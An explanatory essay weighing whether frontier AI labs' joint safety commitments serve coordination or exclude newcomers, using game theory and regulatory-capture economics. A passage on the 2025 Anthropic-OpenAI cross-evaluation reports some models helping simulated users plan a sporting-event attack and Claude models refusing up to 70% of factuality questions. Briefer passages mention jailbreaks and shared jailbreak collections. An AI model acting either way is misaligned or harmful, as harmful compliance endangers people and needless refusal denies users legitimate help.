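# Safety commitments by competing AI labs: coordination or a barrier to entry?

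## What have rival AI developers promised, and what is in dispute?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises that no law required. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in extreme cases, hold them back. They usually made these promises as a group, often at a government's invitation. Many of these companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They also compete directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to many of the same customers, and a firm that holds a model back for a few months risks losing some of them.

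Observers disagree about why competitors would make these promises. One explanation is coordination: no firm can slow down alone without falling behind, so each accepts restraint on condition that the others do too, with some way to check on them and respond to cheating. The other main explanation is that the promises serve incumbents, the firms already established in the market, by preparing the way for rules that incumbents can afford and newcomers cannot. Such rules would be a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than incumbents.

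The dispute is about as old as the promises, but it intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the leading developers to slow down together and wanted the US government to mediate. David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", accused the developers of wanting antitrust law set aside so that they could "form a cartel". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that takes Sacks's side, quotes him.

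### The shared promises

The series of commitments began on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) archives that day's fact sheet, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text, lists eight commitments. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking their models to find faults, with special attention to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models and to publish a report with each significant new release, covering the safety tests and the model's limits. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and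 anyone who obtains them has the model. The eighth commitment imposes no restraint, since it is a promise to build frontier systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies limited the model-specific duties to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of the time. A small firm with a weaker model could have signed and taken on very few duties. The commitments do not specify whether the frontier is fixed at that date or moves as the field advances. If it is fixed, the duties will apply to more companies as their models surpass GPT-4. If it moves, they will mainly apply to whichever companies are leading at the time.

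The companies meant to keep their voluntary promises until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect, and the White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, and *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again described the promises as a bridge to government action.

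The text left one large gap. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) points out that the text gave no guidance on when a company should publish a model's weights. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and others can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. Meta had released some of its most advanced models this way, while most of the other signatories had been more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. The seven companies agreed only that weights should be released when the company intends it and the security risks have been considered, which left Meta free to keep publishing. They also left open how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, so a company could find a serious problem and release the model anyway without plainly breaking its word.

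On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House meeting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. They did so partly to keep a promise, since all seven signatories had agreed to set up or join a body for developing shared safety standards. The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, set out plans for safety research, best practices and information sharing between companies and governments. The founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to help with the work. But they defined frontier models as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, would require an applicant to have a model more capable than any existing one. Later criteria are less strict but still favour large developers, since those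 on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page include evidence of "the expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale" such models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, bringing the membership to six.

The Forum drew suspicion on its first day. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described it in the headline as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby".

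The next shared promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. They included all seven White House signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), as well as IBM and Elon Musk's xAI. The other seven came from outside the United States: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its list. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

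The Seoul promises go further than those of 2023 because they include a procedure for stopping. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company sets thresholds in advance for when a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced. The company then assesses how close its models are to those thresholds and describes the safeguards it will apply. If these cannot keep the risk below a threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The wording, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation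 that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a different sort of commitment because it is backed by law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of general-purpose models, and further duties on the few whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies may sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters. Under the transparency and copyright chapters, which are for all providers, signatories document their models on a standard form and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The safety and security chapter is for the makers of the most advanced models, who must, among other things, define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not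 yet reached.

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as much smaller firms such as Pleias and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article. Providers that do not sign are still bound by the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

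Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in all of these arrangements. Meta's record is harder to fit to either explanation. It signed at the White House and in Seoul, joined the Forum a day before the Seoul summit, and then refused to sign the one text backed by law. The smaller European signatories don't fit easily with a simple account of exclusion, since they accepted a code that is supposed to burden firms like them. However, a firm without a systemic-risk model can skip the code's most demanding chapter.

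Companies continued to sign safety commitments in 2026. Six signed a White House accord on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. In November, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising to disclose known risks and provide mechanisms for interrupting their models. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

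### How a promise becomes a rule for others

Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them, so the Seoul commitments do not restrict DeepSeek, which is not a party to them. If Anthropic spends three extra months testing a model, it bears the expense and DeepSeek gets three months to catch up. A promise of restraint therefore cannot by itself keep a newcomer out, and may well help it. Where the law gives a promise force, it does so against the company that made it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive practices, and a public promise that the company secretly ignores is a natural target.

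A promise becomes a barrier only if someone makes it a condition that outsiders must also meet, most obviously through legislation. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Seoul signatories had voluntarily promised something close to this, but the law binds any company that meets its definition, whether or not it made that promise. The burden on newcomers depends on which companies count as "large", and such a law can exempt small firms entirely.

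In Europe, by contrast, legislators imposed the duties first, and the Code followed as a convenient way to meet them. The burden on a company that has not signed therefore comes from the AI Act, though the Code may add to it. The Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, while a company that complies another way has to persuade regulators that its method is good enough.

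Promises can also spread through purchasing. If a government department or a large bank decided to buy AI services only from suppliers with a published safety framework and an outside audit, an uncertified newcomer could still legally sell its services, but it would lose some of the customers it most needs to grow. The buyer might base its requirements on promises the best-known firms have already made simply because that is about the quickest way to tell careful suppliers from careless ones, without any interest in protecting incumbents.

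Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It is to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can shut a firm out of its trade because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it. The AI body would start with no such power, but it would gain some if insurers, customers or regulators began to treat its approval as the minimum. The three founders would then have had a large part in setting that minimum.

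Safety promises generally do not affect companies that have not made them, but membership groups are a partial exception. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in frontier AI. A company that does not qualify for membership loses nothing it had before, but it may have to discover at its own expense what its larger rivals tell one another. The Forum's founders also promised a public library of safety tests, which anyone could use and which would save small developers money. Neither effect looks large enough to decide which companies survive in the market.

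A company's request for binding law does not settle whether it sincerely wants restraint, because a company that wants to burden its rivals would ask for one too. A sincere company has good reason to want a law that binds everyone, since under a purely voluntary arrangement any rival that stays outside can take its customers while it waits. Townhall treats Amodei's wish to have the US government involved as the strongest evidence for Sacks's charge, but someone who sincerely wanted competitors to slow down together, and feared that antitrust law forbade it, would ask for the same thing. Better evidence would be which firms the proposed law covers, how much compliance costs a small firm, and whether the company still supports the law when a clause would hurt its own business.

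Sacks calls all this "regulatory capture", which means bending public rules towards the interests of the firms they are supposed to govern. Capture can make rules either weaker or stricter. In 2023 Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who writes on lobbying, told Confino that regulators would always know less about the technology than the companies do. He thought it was up to policymakers to make sure that the companies' advice did not lead to lax rules. The complaint in Townhall three years later is nearly the opposite, that Anthropic could pass a federal approval process and a start-up could not. Both complaints are about capture, but evidence for one is often evidence against the other, because a rule too weak to trouble OpenAI is unlikely to keep anybody else out.

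### Motive and effect

Besides coordination and exclusion, a company may make promises because it hopes to head off a stricter law, or because a reputation for care helps it win customers and recruit staff. Within weeks of the White House meeting, Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Different explanations can apply to different firms, because the signatories have different businesses. A restriction on publishing weights would threaten Meta's open-weight models but barely affect Anthropic, which doesn't release its weights. Different explanations can also apply to different promises by the same firm. Anthropic would guard its unreleased weights even if it had no concern for safety, because they are its most valuable trade secret, so its promise to do so is very weak evidence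 of its motives. Keeping the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model could cost a company a great deal of revenue, so its behaviour when it has such a model would be much better evidence of what it wants.

Even a single promise may have mixed motives. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, the European director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, says that many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also describes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as commercially vulnerable, with cheaper open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones by one Mozilla estimate. People at such companies can easily come to believe sincerely in a danger when the remedy suits their employer, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they would still believe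 in it if they worked elsewhere.

The motive for a safety promise is worth judging separately from its effect. Suppose a developer believes, without considering its rivals, that nobody should release a frontier model without six months of outside testing, and persuades a legislature to require it. A newcomer with only enough money to operate for four months would still go out of business. Or suppose a developer invites outside testers purely for publicity. If they find that the model gives usable help with a biological weapon and the developer fixes the fault, the public is still safer.

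The motives behind safety rules and the rules' effect on small firms are separate questions, but evidence about one is often used to answer the other. A Townhall column, for example, reports financial ties between Anthropic's investors and groups that campaign for AI regulation. If the account is accurate, those ties are relevant to motive and to whether an evaluator linked to the same donors is independent, but not to whether an audit requirement would ruin a start-up. The column's other main argument is relevant to that, because an audit that costs about the same for every firm takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. This argument doesn't depend on whether Amodei was sincere in his essay, and a law that exempted small firms would resolve the objection either way.

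## How could shared promises restrain a race between rivals?

According to the coordination explanation, developers can sincerely want a slower race and still be unable to slow down. A small game with two developers, A and B, shows why. Each can either go fast or be careful, which means holding back its next model until it has tested the model and fixed any problems it found. The numbers are illustrative and represent everything a developer cares about, including its profits and its chance of suffering in a disaster.

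| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 6 for being careful too and 8 for going fast, because it reaches customers first. If B goes fast, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both labs go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful.

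Signing a joint statement leaves the numbers as they were, so each developer would still gain by breaking its word. To change the choice, someone has to be able to catch a cheat and make it pay. Let p be the chance that someone catches a developer going fast, and s the penalty it then pays, in the same units as the payoffs. Going fast now costs p times s on average. Against a careful rival it brings 8 − ps, compared with 6 for being careful, so care is at least as good once ps reaches 2. Against a fast rival the comparison is between 2 − ps and 1, and a ps of 1 is enough. Care is therefore the best choice in both cases once p times s is at least 2. (At exactly 2, a developer with a careful rival is indifferent.)

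If an inspector has a one-in-four chance of noticing cheating, the penalty must be 8 to deter it, which is everything the cheat hoped to win. If detection is certain, a penalty of 2 is enough. When the expected penalty ps (the chance of detection times the penalty) is between 1 and 2, each developer prefers to go fast if the other is careful and to be careful if the other goes fast, so the likely result is that one firm shows restraint and the other doesn't.

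Retaliation by the other developer can replace a fine as the penalty for cheating. If A and B play the game every year, B can respond to one year of cheating by going fast from then on. A would gain 2 in the first year and lose 4 in every later one, so cheating doesn't benefit A if it values a payoff next year at least a third as much as the same payoff now. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue more generally that rivals cooperate more easily when they expect to meet again. But retaliation deters cheating only if B can detect it and A expects the game to continue long enough for the later losses to matter. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warn that very rapid progress in AI would make the game more like a single round.

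### The outsider problem

The pact can fail if a third developer, C, stays outside it and goes fast whatever A and B do. Even if enforcement between A and B works perfectly and both are careful, C could take so many of their customers that each gets only 1.5 instead of 6. Each would get 2 if they dropped the pact and raced as well, so both would be better off without it. A heavier penalty for cheating wouldn't help, because A and B would still do better by leaving the pact. They need C to follow the same rule, and if C won't volunteer, they need a government to require it to.

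A request for universal rules therefore doesn't by itself reveal a wish to exclude anyone.

On the same numbers, this defence applies only to strong rivals. If C is a start-up that lowers the members' payoff from 6 to 5.5, the pact is still much better for them than racing, so they can leave C alone. The pact fails only if C is strong enough to push their payoff below 2. A well-funded rival near the frontier might be, but a ten-person firm adapting someone else's model almost certainly isn't. A company that wanted only to protect a pact would also worry a lot about rivals abroad. As Askell and colleagues note, AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a strict law in one country may lead other countries to compete for them with looser rules.

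### What makes a race more dangerous

Real developers also choose how careful to be, and there are usually more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features in a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

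They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own precautions. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win. Winning is worth more to it when enmity is high, and the cut raises its chances more when μ is low, because skill then matters little compared with cutting precautions. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the loss balance when precautions equal μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Extra teams raise the danger because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

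Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", halving the enmity between teams can cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, and also mentions agreements in which teams take more precautions than they would choose on their own. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. When capabilities are public, the leading team knows how far ahead it is and takes precautions equal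 to its lead divided by the level of enmity, so it takes hardly any when a rival is close behind. This doesn't count against all inspection, because the danger comes from knowing about capabilities. The parties to a pact need to know about each other's precautions, which nobody in the model inspects.

Fewer teams usually means less danger in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Someone who accepted the model and cared only about safety could therefore want fewer competitors, which makes it hard to keep coordination and exclusion apart. But if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a highly capable team that had no need to cut corners.

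The model also assumes that the race has a finishing line and a very large prize for crossing it first. Askell and colleagues are less sure about both. They think AI development may be an endless race to stay ahead, and they note that late entrants to a market sometimes do better by learning from the leader's research. If going first were worth little, the 8 in the two-developer game would fall towards 6 and the developers would hardly need a pact.

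### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five conditions that make a firm more willing to cooperate. The firm trusts the others to cooperate, expects to benefit a lot if they all take care, would lose little if the others cheated, would gain little by cheating itself, and expects a bad outcome if they all race. The last four conditions correspond to the four payoffs in the game's table.

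Trust makes no difference in the game above, because A would go fast even if it were certain that B would be careful. It can change A's choice only if the payoffs change. Suppose buyers came to value safety so highly that mutual care was worth 9 to each developer. A would then be careful if it thought B more likely than not to do the same, so evidence about B's intentions would be useful.

The paper therefore recommends correcting false beliefs about risk, collaborating on research, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high standards. OpenAI made an early attempt to deal with close rivals in its 2018 charter. As the paper recounts, the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That sentence does not specify who decides when a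 project is close enough or which projects qualify.

This vagueness keeps p low even when everybody is watching. Askell and colleagues admit that their game treats care as a yes-or-no choice that everyone can see, whereas real firms can be slightly or unintentionally careless, and their rivals may be unable to tell whether they have kept an agreement. If a Seoul signatory raises one of its self-set risk thresholds just before a release, its rivals may suspect a breach but would find it hard to prove one.

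### The race to the top

Amodei has a strategy for changing rivals' incentives without a pact, which he calls a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz explains it in the newsletter thezvi, in a review of Amodei's second essay on pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic aims to show that a responsible practice is possible, then relies on market-like pressure to spread it. For example, Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

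In the game, this rewards care instead of penalizing speed, and a reward of 2 or more would be enough. Nobody has to sign anything, and outsiders feel the pressure too if they want the same recruits. The strategy probably suits easy, visible practices, such as publishing a safety report, better than holding back a profitable model for six months. Recruits may admire the delay, but customers can buy a rival's model in the meantime. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts people.

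His main objection is that Anthropic, in order to set an example, also races towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and other companies respond by speeding up as well as by copying its good practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and he adds that a company can set an example from second place. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the objection some support, because a strong new competitor just behind the leader shrinks the lead that would have let the leader be careful. However, a lab far behind the frontier would probably attract fewer of the recruits whose choices are supposed to influence other labs. The disagreement depends largely on how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can observe.

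Amodei writes in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### What rivals have set up together

The most developed joint arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers attempts to steal or tamper with models, flaws such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and "capabilities of concern", such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a company may use what it learns, all related to safety or security. For example, a company could use a rival's warning to repair its own safeguards.

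Members seem to use the arrangement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, though it doesn't say which ones.

The agreement obliges members to do very little. The Forum describes it as voluntary, as did its executive director when he testified before a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum hasn't published the text. Its public descriptions mention limits on how a recipient may use information, but no duty to report any particular discovery, no inspector and no penalty for withholding information. A member could presumably receive the others' information for years and contribute nothing, although the others might then stop sharing.

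The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't require any member to delay a model, so it doesn't restrain the race directly. It makes caution easier, because a firm can learn about a jailbreak from a rival instead of from an attack on its own customers. Even a company with no interest in slowing down would want that, so membership is weak evidence of a wish to coordinate. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with other frontier companies, which suggests that the agreement isn't meant to keep useful knowledge from them. In the Forum's May 2026 account, however, this was still only an intention.

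In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to inspection when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results for four OpenAI models, and OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 the same day. Each company switched off or relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

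Both companies were willing to criticize each other's models. Anthropic's researchers found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, but reported that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, and that they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini did. A competitor has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, but it also has a reason to be gentle when the other company is testing its models in the same month. Outsiders can't easily tell how much that affected the results.

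All six models were already on the market, so no release depended on the results. Each company worked through the other's public interface, and Anthropic couldn't run tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. The exercise didn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, about three weeks before the two reports appeared. Neither company described any duty to fix what the other found, or any penalty for a bad result beyond the publicity. OpenAI wrote that laboratories should "continue to hold each other accountable", but both companies called the exercise a pilot.

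### The signs of real coordination

A pact that restrained the race would need more than the Forum's agreement or the 2025 tests provide. Each company's restraint should depend on what the others do. The companies would state what they will do if their rivals join and if they don't, and they would tighten or relax their restraint together. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff, somewhat resembles this arrangement. Matching a popular pledge can also be good marketing, so it is stronger evidence of reciprocity if the company would withdraw its pledge when its rival broke theirs.

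Verification would require someone outside a company to see its models before release and to be free to tell the other members about a breach. A developer's own report that it followed its own framework adds little to p. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) describes talks between the three companies. If those talks lead to tests of unreleased models, that would be a real advance on 2025.

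Restraint should also require giving something up. In the game, a careful developer with a careful rival accepts a payoff of 6 instead of 8. A real developer should be able to point to a particular model it held back, or a contract it lost, while a competitor was selling. Delays a company needed anyway, to finish a product or find enough computing power, don't count as restraint.

Members or a regulator would need some way to penalize a company that cheats. They could fine it or expel it from a body whose approval customers require, or the other members could stop restraining themselves. Askell and colleagues also suggest rewards that a company could lose by cheating, such as early access to the newest computing hardware. They add that self-regulation may need backing from a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties.

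A price-fixing cartel also needs reciprocity, checks and punishments, and its members give up sales they could have made by undercutting one another. These signs can therefore distinguish a working agreement from an empty promise, but they don't show whether the agreement serves the public. How the members treat an outsider that offers to follow their rules is a better test of that. In the game, C's consent raises A and B from 1.5 back to 6, so sincere coordinators should want to keep the cost of joining low, and would publish their tests and help a smaller firm run them. A company that wanted C out of the market would have reason to raise that cost.

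## How could safety rules keep new competitors out?

The accusation that AI developers use safety to keep newcomers out is a claim about both what safety rules do and why developers want them. It has five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step in the argument | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents face a real threat from entrants | Cheaper rival products, falling prices, customers who switch |
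| Safety rules carry fixed costs, which a firm pays whatever its size | Bills for audits, testing and staff at firms of different sizes |
| Those costs weigh more on small firms | The same bills as a share of revenue or funding, after any exemptions |
| Incumbents can shape the rules | Drafts and amendments that show whose wording lawmakers adopted |
| Incumbents promote safety for that reason | Choices that make sense only if the aim is to burden rivals |

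The claims about costs concern effects, and a good accountant could largely settle them. Only the last claim is about motive. The threat from entrants gives incumbents a reason to exclude rivals, and their influence over lawmakers gives them an opportunity, but neither shows that they are trying to do so.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economic theory behind the suspicion comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. He argued that American oil refiners had wanted import quotas rather than cash from the government because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. The quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Stigler proposed that any industry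 with enough political power will use it to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits comes closest to the case of a safety rule. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits. Heavy trucks damage roads, which was a legitimate reason for limits, but the railways also wanted strict limits because they were losing freight to trucks. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers used more trucks, where the railways carried freight over longer distances (trucks competed poorly on long hauls), and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Road conditions and railway interests both seem to have affected the limits.

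Texas and Louisiana had a more revealing rule. Trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served just one could carry 14,000. A second station on the route doesn't increase the damage a truck does to the road. When a rule's burden depends on competition instead of danger, that is much better evidence of motive than the rule's existence.

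Stigler's theory has limits. According to an essay in ProMarket, his most famous sentence, about industries acquiring regulation, is too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Even in his own evidence, regulation doesn't always favour large firms. Under oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. An AI law that exempts small developers would fit that pattern.

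A rule can also be good for the public and bad for small firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, with drug approval as an example. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can afford it far more easily than a small innovator. Harm to start-ups is therefore not enough reason for legislators to reject an AI testing law.

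### When burdening a rival pays

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a dominant firm gains by raising its smaller rivals' costs. Selling at a loss, the more familiar way to drive out a rival, costs money now in the hope of profits later. Higher costs, by contrast, make rivals produce less straight away, so the dominant firm can raise its price or sell more even if none of them closes. Salop and Scheffman mention that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

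The strategy is profitable if the dominant firm can raise its price by more than its average cost rises while selling the same amount. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer sells 100 million units of AI service a year at $10 each. A new rule makes its rivals reduce their output, so the developer can sell the same amount at $10.50. If complying costs the developer 20 cents a unit, it gains $30 million a year. At 60 cents a unit, it loses $10 million a year, unless it can make up the loss by changing how much it sells.

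How far the price can rise depends on the rivals' share of the market, r, and on how customers and rivals respond to price. When the price rises by 1%, let d be the percentage by which customers cut their purchases and s the percentage by which rivals expand their output. In Salop and Scheffman's model, if the cost to rivals of supplying one more unit rises by a dollar, the dominant firm can raise its price by rs/(rs + d) dollars. If d and s are both 1 and rivals hold 40% of the market, the increase is about 29 cents. If customers can't easily do without the product, so that d is only 0.2, the increase is 67 cents. But if d is 1 and rivals hold just 10% of the market, the increase is only 9 cents. A firm with weak rivals therefore gains little now from burdening them, and its reason for doing so would have to be that they might grow.

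### A fixed cost and an exemption

Many safety duties, such as a yearly audit, cost about the same regardless of how many customers a firm has. A hypothetical rule could cost every developer $10 million a year, while another version could exempt firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |
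| $600 million | 1.7% of revenue | 1.7% of revenue |
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |

The exemption spares the smallest firm a cost that would probably have ruined it. The firm with $600 million in revenue still pays 1.7% of it, over thirty times the share that the $20 billion firm pays, but that is unlikely to stop a growing company. A firm that grows from $495 million to $505 million loses the exemption and takes on the full $10 million cost, which equals its added revenue. A legislature could soften this jump by phasing in the duties.

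Revenue can also be a poor measure of what a firm can afford. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and sold almost nothing could easily pay $10 million. An exemption based on revenue would still excuse it from the tests, even if it were training a model as dangerous as any incumbent's.

A higher fixed cost doesn't change a rival's cost of supplying one more unit, so it gives the rivals that remain no new reason to charge more. An incumbent gains only if some rivals leave or never enter. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that raising fixed costs can be profitable for an incumbent even when its own rise as much as everyone else's, or more. This is because profit per firm usually falls steeply as the first few competitors arrive and more gently after that. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars a year, follow this pattern.

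| Firms in the market | Profit of each before fixed costs | After fixed costs of 150 | After fixed costs of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 400 | 250 | 175 |
| Three | 225 | 75 | 0 |
| Four | 144 | −6 | −81 |

When fixed costs are $150 million, the market can support three firms, each making a profit of $75 million. A rule then adds $75 million to each firm's costs. If all three stayed, they would make no profit, so one leaves. The other two then make $175 million each, more than double their earlier profit, even after paying the full cost of the rule. Their customers have one fewer supplier. Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that a firm that seems to be arguing against its own interest may expect the rule to remove a competitor. A developer's willingness to bear a rule's cost is therefore weak evidence that it is acting in the public interest.

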